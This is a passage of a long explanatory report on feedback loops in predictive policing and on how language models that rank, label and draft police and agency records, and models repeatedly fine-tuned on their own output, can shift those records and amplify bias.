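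Some apparent improvements were also misleading. In several settings, the racial gap shrank because police attention was shifting from one group of neighbourhoods to the other. Semsar and colleagues expect the gap would have widened again once the second group received the larger share.

The study has three limitations as evidence about the feedback loop. It treats the city's recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred, so simulated officers can find only offences that were already on record. The trends also mix the effect of feedback with ordinary changes in where crimes happened during the year. Finally, like the Oakland and FRA simulations, it assumes that patrols do not deter anyone, an assumption that only field evidence can test.

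### What happened when officers received the maps

It is unclear how often officers acted on the predictions. The Markup asked police forces for the software's logs of visits to predicted squares, and almost all refused. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to fewer than 2 per cent of predictions, according to records that may have been incomplete. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the locations. The Markup also obtained arrest data from 11 departments and found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. Matching arrest rates would be expected if the patrols hardly changed, and in that case the software could not have created much of a feedback loop in those places.

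*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from the best-known field experiment, a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, a division's officers received a map with 20 squares to patrol when they had spare time. An algorithm picked the squares on randomly chosen days, and a crime analyst picked them on the others. Officers were not supposed to know which method had been used.

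Two of the three authors, Brantingham and Mohler, had a commercial interest in the trial's result. Isaac writes that they turned their research into PredPol in January 2012, while the trial was running. Isaac himself had co-written the best-known critique of the algorithm. He questions whether the officers did not know where the maps came from, and quotes a captain from one of the divisions who said he got a daily report "from PredPol". However, the captain said this in 2013, after the trial in his division had ended, and he may have been describing later practice.

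The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the squares. The total number of arrests in each division did not change significantly either. Inside the squares, however, there were about twice as many arrests when the algorithm had chosen them:

| Division | Arrests in analyst's squares | Arrests in algorithm's squares | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
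|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's squares had two to three times as many reported crimes, so arrests per crime did not rise, and in Foothill they fell significantly (last two columns). Officers seem to have made more arrests in those squares because more crime happened there, which is the authors' explanation.

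The finding about ethnicity is uncertain because it rests on few arrests inside the squares. Black people made up 49 per cent of those arrested in the analysts' squares and 56 per cent in the algorithm's. A rough calculation from the pooled counts puts the true share with the algorithm between 2 percentage points lower and 17 points higher than with the analysts, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one. The study also compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may have had the same bias. Brantingham and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether the arrests in both groups were biased to begin with, and that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in an arrest.

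The trial provides even less evidence about feedback. The algorithm used crimes that the public had reported, so the extra arrests inside the squares did not become training data. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated within the same division and added to the same crime records, so a loop that built up over the months would have affected the maps on both kinds of day, and comparing them would not have revealed it. Testing long-run retraining would require keeping whole areas on one method for a long time.

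The trial found some sign of deterrence. At the average level of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 per cent on algorithm days, which was statistically significant, and by 3.5 per cent on analyst days, which was not. The difference between the two was not significant either. Isaac describes a randomized trial of another predictive system, in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no significant change in property crime.

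*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) gives more detailed evidence of how patrols affect the records. Jabri studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol chose the 24 highest-risk squares in each district for every shift. Comparing these squares with the rest of the city would be misleading, because the software picks them for having more crime. A change in the software made it possible to avoid this problem.

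Until 20 November 2019, the day-shift predictions relied on aggravated assault, robbery, vehicle theft, car break-ins, and calls about gunfire. The jurisdiction then added burglaries of homes and businesses, and officers began to receive a different set of squares. PredPol kept calculating the old set without sending it to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare squares chosen by the old formula that officers had seen with those they had not. Jabri also adjusted for each square's recent crimes and for the new predictions.

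When officers received a square, serious property and violent crime there fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, or roughly 30 per cent of the 9.3 average in predicted squares. The total for each square and its eight neighbours also fell, so crime did not seem to move next door. A second method, which compared squares just above and below PredPol's cut-off, gave a drop of about 5 per 1,000. This estimate is less certain because Jabri had to reconstruct the software's hidden risk scores with a neural network, which classified about 92 per cent of cases correctly.

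Calls about gunfire rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 squares, which is more than the average for predicted squares. Recorded traffic incidents rose by about 0.8, against an average of 1.7, but this increase was only marginally significant.

The effects on arrests differed by race. Arrests of White people for serious violent crime fell in the predicted squares, while arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. This difference was marginally significant inside the squares and clearer when Jabri included the neighbouring ones. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise, again with marginal significance, while arrests of White and Hispanic people showed no clear change. For serious property crime, Jabri found no clear difference between Black and White arrestees.

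The study covers one jurisdiction, and Jabri had no record of where patrol cars went, so the estimates describe the effect of assigning officers a square, whether or not they drove there. The estimates also depend on an official's statement that the change in the software came about more or less at random. Even so, the study measures how the number of records changes when the software sends police to a place, which the simulations had to assume.

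### Why the type of offence matters

Jabri's results suggest that a loop can run in either direction. If sending officers to a square reduces the number of records that go back into the model, the forecast for that square falls and the loop corrects itself. If it increases them, the forecast rises and the loop feeds itself. The estimates for the three kinds of record are as follows:

| Record | Who usually creates it | Change per 1,000 squares per shift | Used by the model? |
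|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | Victims and witnesses | −2.9 | Yes, with burglaries of homes and businesses only from November 2019 |
| Calls about gunfire | Residents or officers | +0.6 | Yes |
| Traffic incidents | Officers | +0.8 | No |

People whose cars are stolen usually tell the police whether or not a patrol was nearby, so patrols affect recorded car theft mainly by preventing some of it. Officers discover almost all recorded seat-belt offences themselves, so more patrols tend to produce more records. The feedback loop would therefore tend to correct itself in a model trained on serious reported crime and reinforce itself in one trained on traffic offences.

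If a model used all three kinds of record and gave them equal weight, Jabri's estimates would imply about one and a half fewer records per 1,000 squares, so deterrence would outweigh the extra discoveries. An agency that gave traffic incidents several times the weight of burglaries could get the opposite result. These figures are rough, because the estimates are uncertain, and they cover only one turn of the loop. Jabri did not track what PredPol predicted after the changed records were added to its data.

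The same patrols could also weaken one feedback loop and strengthen another. In the jurisdiction Jabri studied, the number of serious crimes in a square fell, but Black people made up a larger share of the remaining arrests. A model that ranks squares by reported crime would lower its forecast, while one that scores people by their arrests would receive data with a larger share of Black residents than before.

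Changes in enforcement can greatly increase the recorded count of a minor offence, even without an algorithm. Isaac cites research on New York, where arrests for having marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police adopted a strategy of pursuing minor offences. The arrests also shifted from transit stations and tourist areas in lower Manhattan to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. A model trained on those records would have treated these changes in arrests as a twentyfold increase in marijuana use and a shift in use to public housing.

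PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that its software does not predict drug crime, and critics fairly objected that Lum and Isaac had chosen an offence the company did not recommend. Lum replied that drug use is one of the few offences for which a survey offers an independent comparison. In any case, actual use has not always matched the company's recommendations. Isaac cites an email in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the software could predict drug crime. The Markup found nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey, where police arrested Black people for cannabis possession at twice the rate of White people. When reporters raised such cases, MacDonald replied that police agencies make their own decisions.

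Minor offences can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Isaac quotes the mathematician Cathy O'Neil on the police in Kent, England, who included nuisance crimes in their PredPol data in 2013 and found that patrolling the squares it predicted was ten times as efficient as patrolling at random. O'Neil attributes this to such offences recurring in the same spots. She may be right, but the patrols may also have inflated the figure, because officers sent to a predicted square see the public drunkenness there while nobody counts it on the next street.

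PredPol's founders and their critics are fairly close on this point. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism "may be warranted" if the inputs change to discretionary crimes or arrests. Their optimism applies to burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Jabri's findings support both the optimism and the pessimism, but they support the optimism more firmly because the fall in serious crime is better established than the rise in traffic incidents.

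How easily officers can see an offence matters as well as how much choice they have about recording it. When FRA's two-district simulation left out reports from residents, all the patrols could end up in the district with less crime if the crime there was easier to spot. For example, officers on patrol might come across street dealing, but could pass an office every day for years without noticing fraud inside.

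The line between reported and discovered offences is not always clear, however. The increase in calls about gunfire that Jabri found may have come from officers who heard shots and called them in themselves, or from residents who were more willing to phone because police were close by. In the second case, a patrol would have raised the number of reported incidents without any change in the amount of shooting. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10 per cent increase in police officers per head went with a 1.5 per cent increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts. That effect is small beside the 30 per cent fall in serious crime that Jabri found, but it would raise recorded crime where police are added, while a fall in crime would lower it.

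Police conduct can also discourage people from reporting crime. After officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, residents of the city's minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected, according to another study that Isaac cites. A model trained on calls would have predicted less crime there and might have directed patrols elsewhere. Research using data from Bogotá has shown that differences in reporting between districts can distort predictions even without such an event.

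There is much less evidence about systems that score people instead of places, though they may leave more room for discretion. Chicago's police used an algorithm to list residents at risk of involvement in gun violence. According to Isaac, an evaluation found that the list had no measurable effect on homicides and that officers often used it to find suspects for unsolved shootings. A newspaper investigation summarised by The Markup found that sheriff's deputies in Pasco County, Florida, made more than 12,500 checks on people their system predicted would offend. Many of the young people on the Pasco list had only one or two earlier arrests. These checks can turn up a missed curfew or a bag of cannabis that police would not otherwise have known about. The resulting record might raise the person's score, but neither account shows how often that happened.

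## How a language model enters an agency's records

PredPol's software could change a police database only by sending officers to places where they then found or prevented crimes. A large language model can similarly direct officials' attention if an agency uses it to rank cases. It can also affect the records by labelling old entries, drafting new ones, and influencing the official who makes and records a decision.

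### Ranking cases for attention

An agency that receives more complaints than it can investigate has to choose among them. An LLM could read each complaint and return a score, or a label such as "urgent". Staff would investigate the highest-ranked complaints and record what they found. If the agency later fine-tuned the model on past complaints and their outcomes, the model's earlier ranking would have determined which complaints had a known outcome.

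ICE's use of commercial LLMs to review and categorise tips comes close to this, because the categories act as a ranking if staff open some of them first. Other agencies may follow. Calder and colleagues list 15 police tasks in England and Wales that LLMs could take on within five years. One is filling in a risk-assessment form from the transcript of a witness interview. Police could well send an officer sooner if the form indicates high risk.

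An invented example shows how much depends on the way the agency codes cases it never examined. A housing inspectorate receives 100 complaints from each of two groups of tenants, A and B, and 10 complaints in each group concern true violations. Inspectors examined 70 complaints from group A and 30 from group B, picked at random within each group, and found 7 violations and 3. The inspectorate then trains a model on these records:

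| Training data | Rate learned for A | Rate learned for B |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints, with uninspected ones coded "no violation" | 7% | 3% |
| Inspected complaints only | 10% | 10% |

Suppose the inspectorate uses the first version and ranks strictly, so that inspectors work down the list until they run out of time. If each group files another 100 complaints the next year, all 100 inspections go to group A. Inspectors find the 10 violations there and miss the 10 in group B. If the inspectorate keeps the same coding and adds the new records to the old, the model learns rates of 8.5 per cent for A and 1.5 per cent for B. If the inspectorate retrains the model only on the latest year, the rates are 10 per cent for A and zero for B.

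Training only on inspected complaints removes the false difference, but the result remains fragile under strict ranking. With 30 inspections and a true rate of 10 per cent, there is about an 18 per cent chance that inspectors find at most one violation in group B. The model would then learn a rate of 3 per cent or less for that group. It would probably rank all of group A's complaints higher, so no further inspections in group B would correct the error. The equal rates also depend on inspectors choosing complaints at random within each group. If they had picked the most suspicious-looking complaints in one group and inspected complaints in the other without screening them, the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described could appear.

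Every step of the policing loop also applies to ranking complaints. The main difference is that a complaint stays on record even if no one inspects it, whereas an offence on an unpatrolled street may never be recorded. If the inspectorate keeps a column showing which complaints it inspected, it can count the ones it skipped and go back to them.

When a model reads the text of complaints instead of a count of incidents, street names or turns of phrase may reveal group membership even if the data has no column for it. LLMs also bring associations from their original training. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes research in which several widely used models received the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. The models were more likely to convict the speakers of African American English.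 An LLM could therefore rank cases unevenly before the agency had trained it on anything, and the resulting inspections would add that unevenness to the agency's records.

### Labelling old records

An agency can also run an LLM over its archive and save the answers as a new column, such as "mental ill health: yes". This doesn't send anyone on patrol or add new incidents to the database, but a loop can still form if the next model trains on the column the last one filled in. A single run can relabel years of records, so the data can change much faster than in policing, where records accumulate one incident at a time.

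The British study by Relins and Birks gives the best idea of how many errors such a column might contain. The logs were too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the researchers needed a model that could run on a single modest graphics card in a secure facility. They chose Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and trained an adapter for it, a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original ones. The training set had 10,000 examples, with 2,000 showing each of the four indicators and 2,000 showing none. GPT-4o-mini had labelled these examples, so the smaller model was trained to reproduce its labels, including any mistakes.

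Relins and Birks split the longer of the 2,977 logs into sections of at most 400 words, which gave 3,850 sections. For each indicator, the model quoted up to two pieces of evidence from a section, then graded any evidence it found as strong, moderate or weak. The researchers ran this five times per section, with some randomness in the output, to see whether the answers agreed.

When the model found no evidence, it usually gave the same answer all five times. Positive answers were much less stable. Only about half to two-thirds of the sections labeled "strong" on most runs received that label on all five, and the model found no evidence in some sections on one run and strong evidence on another. It could not consistently separate weak from moderate evidence, so the researchers merged the middle grades into an "uncertain" category. An agency that ran the model once and saved the answer could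 not tell a stable label from an unstable one.

Taking the majority of five runs did not make the positive labels accurate. One of the researchers checked 250 sections by hand and agreed with more than 96 per cent of the "no evidence" labels for every indicator. For substance misuse, however, only 16 of the 34 "strong" labels held up. The model took hotel stays for homelessness, hospital visits for mental ill health and drinking for drug use. Relins and Birks used the results of this check to correct the totals:

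| Indicator | Logs with any evidence, model's labels | Logs with any evidence, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% |

The model flagged 290 logs for homelessness, while the corrected estimate is 87. If that estimate is right, at least 70 per cent of the flags were wrong. A later model trained on the uncorrected flags would learn to treat a night in a hotel as a sign of homelessness. The model undercounted mental ill health, labelling 12.1 per cent of logs as having strong evidence of it, compared with a corrected share of 17.1 per cent.

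Human coding may have been no better. Control-room operators had flagged 358 of the logs for mental ill health, but the model found no evidence of it in 121 of those. It found strong evidence in another 220 logs that operators had not flagged. When the researchers read some of the logs where the model and operators disagreed, they found prank calls and dropped calls among the flagged ones and explicit mentions of suicidality among the unflagged ones. Operators may sometimes have known things that were not recorded in the log. Still, an agency that trained on its existing codes instead of using an LLM could be relying on worse data.

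The instructions given to the model also affect what gets recorded. Relins and Birks told it to ignore recreational use of cannabis and cocaine when looking for substance misuse. That was a reasonable choice, but if an agency later dropped the exclusion, its records would show a rise in substance misuse even if people's drug use had not changed.

The study measured the errors of a single pass, which is where a feedback loop would start, but it did not run the loop. The adapter's training data came from Boston, not from the British force, and nobody retrained the model on the labels it produced. Relins and Birks argue strongly against using such labels to flag or prioritise individual cases, even after several runs, because their correction works only for totals.

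Labels can be much more accurate when the answer is a plain fact in the text. Shen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Adapted Pipeline for Structured Information Extraction from Police Incident Announcements*, fine-tuned a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 4,933 announcements that police departments posted on the social network Weibo in 2019 and 2020. Two postgraduate students labelled the examples independently, and a professor settled their disagreements. The fine-tuned model identified whether anyone had died with over 98 per cent accuracy and gave the exact number of deaths about 95 per cent of the time. The students disagreed mostly about how to describe the illegal act and the police response, which are closer to what an enforcement agency would want for choosing targets. Even accurate extraction cannot recover what the police left out of their announcements.

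### Drafting the report

An LLM has a more direct effect on the records when it writes them. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and many police body cameras, sells a drafting tool called Draft One. It works in four steps:

1. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera.
2. An LLM turns the dialogue into a police narrative and leaves marked gaps.
3. The officer fills the gaps, edits the text and signs it.
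4. The report enters the records system, where a later model may train on it.

Axon's tool uses a variant of ChatGPT, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. By default, Axon limits the tool to minor incidents and charges, but agencies can lift the limit. Other products work from facts that the officer types or gives in a spoken interview, and some also analyse video. In Britain, Calder and colleagues describe a trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary of an LLM tool that produced witness statements in the standard format.

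Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, found that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI to draft reports. San Diego's police prohibited AI-written reports earlier in 2026, then on 31 July asked companies for information about a drafting tool, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million. McWhinney (2026), in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*, reported that the department said it wanted to let officers respond to calls more quickly.

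The LLM drafts a report after the stop or arrest has happened, so it does not choose where officers go. Drafting need not change the number of records, although officers who save time on paperwork might make more stops. As in the policing loop, records produced with a model's help can become training data. But here the model influences the wording of the records, so a phrase, an error or an omission can pass from one model to the next.

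A draft is likely to omit facts because the transcript contains only what the microphone picked up. If an officer searched a car because of a smell that nobody mentioned aloud, the draft will lack the reason for the search. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes an analysis that compares Draft One's drafts with the reports officers submitted. It lists the kinds of material officers may add, including items found at the scene, statements by witnesses and suspects, and details of charges and earlier offences. Drafts presumably tend to miss these things, and an officer in a hurry might not add them.

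The tool can also change what officers say while the camera is recording. Axon says many officers have reported speaking more thoroughly because the audio will become a report. That may produce a fuller record, but it also gives the officer's spoken account more weight than anything a silent bystander did.

*How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, describes 2025 tests of three kinds of drafting technology at Carnegie Mellon University. In one assault case, the input recorded that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, but not why. The draft added that the victim had refused to go. If officers don't catch such errors, a model trained on many of these reports could learn that assault victims tend to refuse treatment.

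The researchers also asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports that contained false statements, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI-written text, so officers with that training might do better. Even so, the result suggests that editing may remove obvious errors but leave plausible ones. In Utah, an AI draft reportedly included an officer turning into a frog because the recording had picked up a film playing in the background. Any officer would delete that, but a false statement about a knife is easier to miss, and nothing would mark it as an error for a model later trained on the report.

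Some prosecutors have decided that review by officers is not enough. EFF reported that the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, refuses police narratives written with AI help. The office's memo described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

#### The Chicago use-of-force reports

Agents can also draft reports with a general chatbot and no special safeguards. In November 2025, US District Judge Sara Ellis issued an opinion on immigration agents' use of force in the Chicago area. In a footnote, she described body-camera footage of an agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asking it to compile a narrative for a report (Lauer 2025, *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, Associated Press). Gizmodo added that the agent reportedly submitted the result as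 the report, a detail that is not in Lauer's account.

Ellis had found that official reports conflicted with the footage. She wrote that using ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". This does not establish how many reports ChatGPT wrote or which errors it caused, and agents can write inaccurate reports without it. But a use-of-force report is supposed to describe what a particular officer saw and thought, and an LLM given one sentence and a few pictures would have had to invent most of that. Ian Adams, a criminologist who serves on a task force on AI in criminal justice, told Lauer this was "the worst of all worlds".

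The same opinion describes a report in which an agent wrote that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", while the video showed them simply standing there when agents first used force, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Federal agents engaged in widespread misrepresentations to justify use of force*. Nothing indicates that a model wrote those words. But if an agency fine-tuned a drafting model on reports like this one, the model could learn to place the phrase before any use of force, whatever the crowd had done.

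#### When a stock phrase takes over

Whether a phrase spreads depends on what share of reports the LLM drafts and how much it overuses the phrase. Suppose officers use "became agitated" in 10 per cent of the reports they write themselves, an LLM drafts half of all reports, and officers don't change its wording. The agency retrains the LLM every year on that year's reports. If the LLM uses the phrase as often as it appears in the training reports, the overall share stays at 10 per cent. If the LLM uses it one and a half times as often, the share rises and levels off at 20 per cent, because officers still write half the reports and use the phrase in only 10 per cent of those.

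If the LLM drafts 90 per cent of reports and overuses the phrase to the same degree, the share of reports containing the phrase keeps rising until it is in every draft and in 91 per cent of all reports. In general, the phrase spreads to every draft if the fraction of reports the LLM drafts, multiplied by its rate of overuse, is greater than one. Officers who delete the phrase reduce that product. An agency could therefore see no problem during a small trial and run into one after extending the tool to every officer.

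#### Telling drafted reports from the rest

To exclude AI-drafted reports from its training data, an agency would first have to find them. Axon says each report's digital audit trail shows the use of Axon's Draft One. But according to EFF, the product doesn't let agencies isolate reports that contain AI-written narrative unless they add their own searchable keyword. Utah and California require labels on such reports, which should make them easier to find there.

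A company might also have reasons to keep certain facts out of a draft. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, cites a training slideshow from Vigilant Solutions, a maker of licence-plate readers, that recommended police leave the readers out of their reports where possible. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells an AI report-writing product. Stanley doubts that any company is yet programming its drafting tool to hide its other products, and offers no evidence of it. But the practice would be hard to detect, and it would omit the reason for a search from the records used to train later models, as reports on the Border Patrol's "whisper" stops do.

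### Influencing the official who decides

An LLM can influence an agency's records even when a person writes them. A caseworker reads the model's summary or recommendation, decides to open an investigation, and enters the decision under her own name. When the agency later trains a model on past decisions, her decision looks like an independent human judgement. If she followed the first model's advice, the new model is partly learning from the old one.

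The best evidence that people adopt a model's bias comes from hiring experiments summarised by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, in which participants chose between job candidates with the help of a biased AI system. When the bias was moderate, participants copied the system's racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious. Human review might therefore let smaller biases through and stop a system only once it had become severely biased.

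Marin-Llobet and colleagues further argue that these decisions flow back into training data, so that bias compounds from one generation of models to the next. This is plausible, but the hiring experiments do not show it, because they measured how people responded to a system and did not retrain it on their choices. Police officers and inspectors may also behave differently from people choosing job candidates in an experiment, because they have more experience of their work but also more cases to get through.

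A North Dakota case shows how far officials can follow a computer's suggestion, although the software was a face-recognition system, not an LLM. Police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps in July 2025 on fraud and theft charges from North Dakota after the software flagged her as a likely match. She had never been to North Dakota and could show that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) argues that an ordinary investigation would have uncovered these facts before the arrest. The software's manufacturer required independent corroboration of any match. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. If a model were trained on arrests instead of court outcomes, her case would count as a correct identification.

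LLMs could have a similar influence later in a case. Calder and colleagues give the example of an LLM that adds something to a witness statement and makes a weak case look strong enough to charge. If the defence noticed such an addition in a strong case, the witness might lose credibility and the prosecution could fail. A model trained on the outcomes would then learn from a mistaken charge in the first case and a mistaken acquittal in the second.

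Decisions become records and then training data, as in policing. Unlike a patrol commander who follows a map, however, the official usually has the case file and could disagree with the model's output. It is hard to tell afterwards whether she did, because her entry looks the same either way. An agency could find no AI-written text in its files and still be training on decisions that came from its model. To tell, it would need to know what the official thought before she saw the output. The Federation of American Scientists' memo points out that drafting reports from body-camera audio creates the same difficulty, because the officer has no opportunity to record an impression of events before reading the draft. Officers who testify months later typically rely on the report for details, so a draft could also shape their testimony.

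### Who trains models on police text

Any of these routes becomes a feedback loop only if someone trains a model on the resulting records. In *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024), Axon promised agencies that their data "is not used to train future Axon AI models". But other Axon documents describe several ways the company learns from agencies' data, at least from agencies in a programme they can leave.

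Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* for customised rules describes the process closest to a feedback loop in report wording. Axon is building a way for Draft One to learn an agency's preferences from pairs of drafts and finished reports. An LLM writes rules describing how officers changed each draft. A second pass merges these into broader rules, and the system keeps only those that apply to more than 60 per cent of the agency's pairs. Later drafts follow the rules that remain. Axon deletes the working copies within six hours and says the rules cover style and formatting, never the content of a case.

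The 60 per cent threshold should keep out the details of individual cases, but it does not guarantee that a rule is harmless. Axon's examples of style include "preferred terminology". If most officers in a department changed "man" to "suspect", the tool could start making the change itself, even for men who were not suspects. The method learns only from what officers change, so a misleading phrase that they routinely leave in place produces no rule against it. Axon does not describe retraining the LLM on the reports, so the method may fall outside the strict definition of a feedback loop, as retrieval from a store of documents does.

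Axon does train a language model on police transcripts for another purpose. Its second *Detailed Description of Use Case*, on synthetic transcripts, describes a model that learns from up to tens of thousands of body-camera transcripts and produces artificial ones. The training adds random noise to limit what the model can learn from any single transcript. Axon's staff use the artificial transcripts to test and improve its products, and customers never see them. An indirect feedback loop is conceivable, because officers who speak differently to suit Draft One change the transcripts, which in turn help Axon improve its products. No published evidence shows that this has noticeably affected reports.

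The clearest case of retraining on users' corrections is a model described by Axon (2026) that places boxes over things an agency needs to hide in video. Its training data include boxes that the model drew and users then kept, changed or deleted. This is a feedback loop by definition, although the model is not an LLM and a box over a face is easier to check than a sentence about a suspect. A box that a user left alone because she did not look closely would count as a success. So would a false mention of a knife if a drafting model learned from the reports that officers signed.

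None of these projects has followed an LLM through several rounds of retraining on an agency's own case files. Relins and Birks fine-tuned a model once, as did Shen and colleagues. Axon's documents describe methods but don't report how the wording of reports changed over time. The available evidence on the effect of many rounds comes from laboratory experiments on repeated fine-tuning.

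## What happens when a language model is fine-tuned repeatedly on its own output

In most laboratory experiments on repeated fine-tuning, researchers train a model, have it write text, train the next model on that text and repeat, usually for three to twenty rounds. After each round they measure a tendency, such as political slant or flattery. Whether the tendency grows depends on the training method, on how the model generates its text, and probably on what the original model was like before fine-tuning.

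### Imitation and preference training

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate examples. For a drafting tool, an example might be a body-camera transcript paired with the finished report. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each successive word of that report.

*Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model to reduce this loss for each pair:

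−log σ(β[log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − log(p(r)/p₀(r))])

Here c is the chosen answer and r is the rejected one. The model in training gives them probabilities p(c) and p(r), and the model at the start of the round gave them p₀(c) and p₀(r). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the start of the round.

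Imitation trains a model to match a set of examples, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor preferred outputs over rejected ones without giving it a fixed target. If each round of DPO starts from the model that the last round produced, the starting model p₀ is reset, and training can move the model further in the same direction.

### Model collapse and early feedback experiments

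Early research focused mainly on the loss of variety. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues described *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models first lose rare cases and eventually produce distorted or repetitive text.

Ordinary sampling is one reason rare cases can disappear. Suppose one safety report in 1,000 mentions a blocked flue, and an agency trains a model on 1,000 reports written by its predecessor. Even if the predecessor reproduced the true rate exactly, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of those reports mentions a blocked flue. The new model would then have no examples to learn from beyond any in its training data before fine-tuning. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained models on logical expressions, which a computer can check for errors. The outputs remained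 correct but became less diverse, and adding fresh data slowed the loss of diversity without stopping it.

Sampling errors can go in any direction, but *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) describes a mechanism that consistently favours the majority. It gives the hypothetical example of photographs of women in hospitals, two-thirds labelled "nurse" and one-third "doctor", with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most probable label calls every new photograph a nurse. Adding enough of these labelled photographs to double the dataset raises the share of nurses from 67 to 83 per cent. A model that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned keeps the share at 67 per cent, although it gets more individual photographs wrong.

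They also proved that if people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k, the total shift cannot exceed (m + k)/m × δ, where δ is the largest difference between a model's outputs and its training data on the measure in question. There is no limit without human labels, but with four model-labelled examples for each human-labelled one, a δ of 1 percentage point limits the total shift to 5 percentage points.

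Their experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fitted this account. The average number of quotation marks in the model's output, a rough sign of repetition, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 over the rounds of fine-tuning when the model sampled its words, but from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable text. With that search, the share of toxic output fell by about 3 percentage points, because the first model was already less toxic than its training data. A feedback loop can therefore also amplify a tendency that people would welcome.

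### A political leaning that grew

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) also used GPT-2 without random sampling. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then trained ten more generations, each on articles generated by the previous one, and used a separate classifier to label each article's slant. The share of right-leaning articles rose from 53.7 per cent in the first fine-tuned model's output to 67.6 per cent in the sixth generation's, then levelled off.

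One original NBC News article referred to "undocumented immigrants". The generated versions used "illegal immigrants" instead, from the first fine-tuned model onwards. A police drafting tool could similarly replace a neutral word with a loaded one, and the change would be easy to miss in any single report.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the classifier was classifying text quite unlike the news articles it was trained on. The text deteriorated over the generations, and even the first model's version of the NBC article repeated whole sentences. But the deterioration probably doesn't fully explain the slant. Of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons in the layers the researchers examined, 3,243 had weights that changed along with the slant and 1,033 had weights that changed along with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 expected by chance. Readable drafts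 are therefore weak evidence that a model's slant is stable.

In one version of the experiment, mixing a random tenth of the human-written articles into each round brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9 per cent by the tenth generation, and keeping all the earlier training data brought it down to 42.7 per cent. In another version, the researchers first trained GPT-2 only on centrist articles. Mixing some of those articles back in kept the text readable, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent.

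Wang, Wu and colleagues count this as a failure to stop bias from growing, but all the real articles in that version were centrist, so the model was moving closer to its human data. Training on human-written records moves a model towards whatever leaning those records have. For an agency with a biased archive, this can keep the model from drifting away from the records, but it also teaches the model their bias.

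### Implanted traits that mostly did not grow

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), the widest test so far, suggests the opposite. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The test used newer models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

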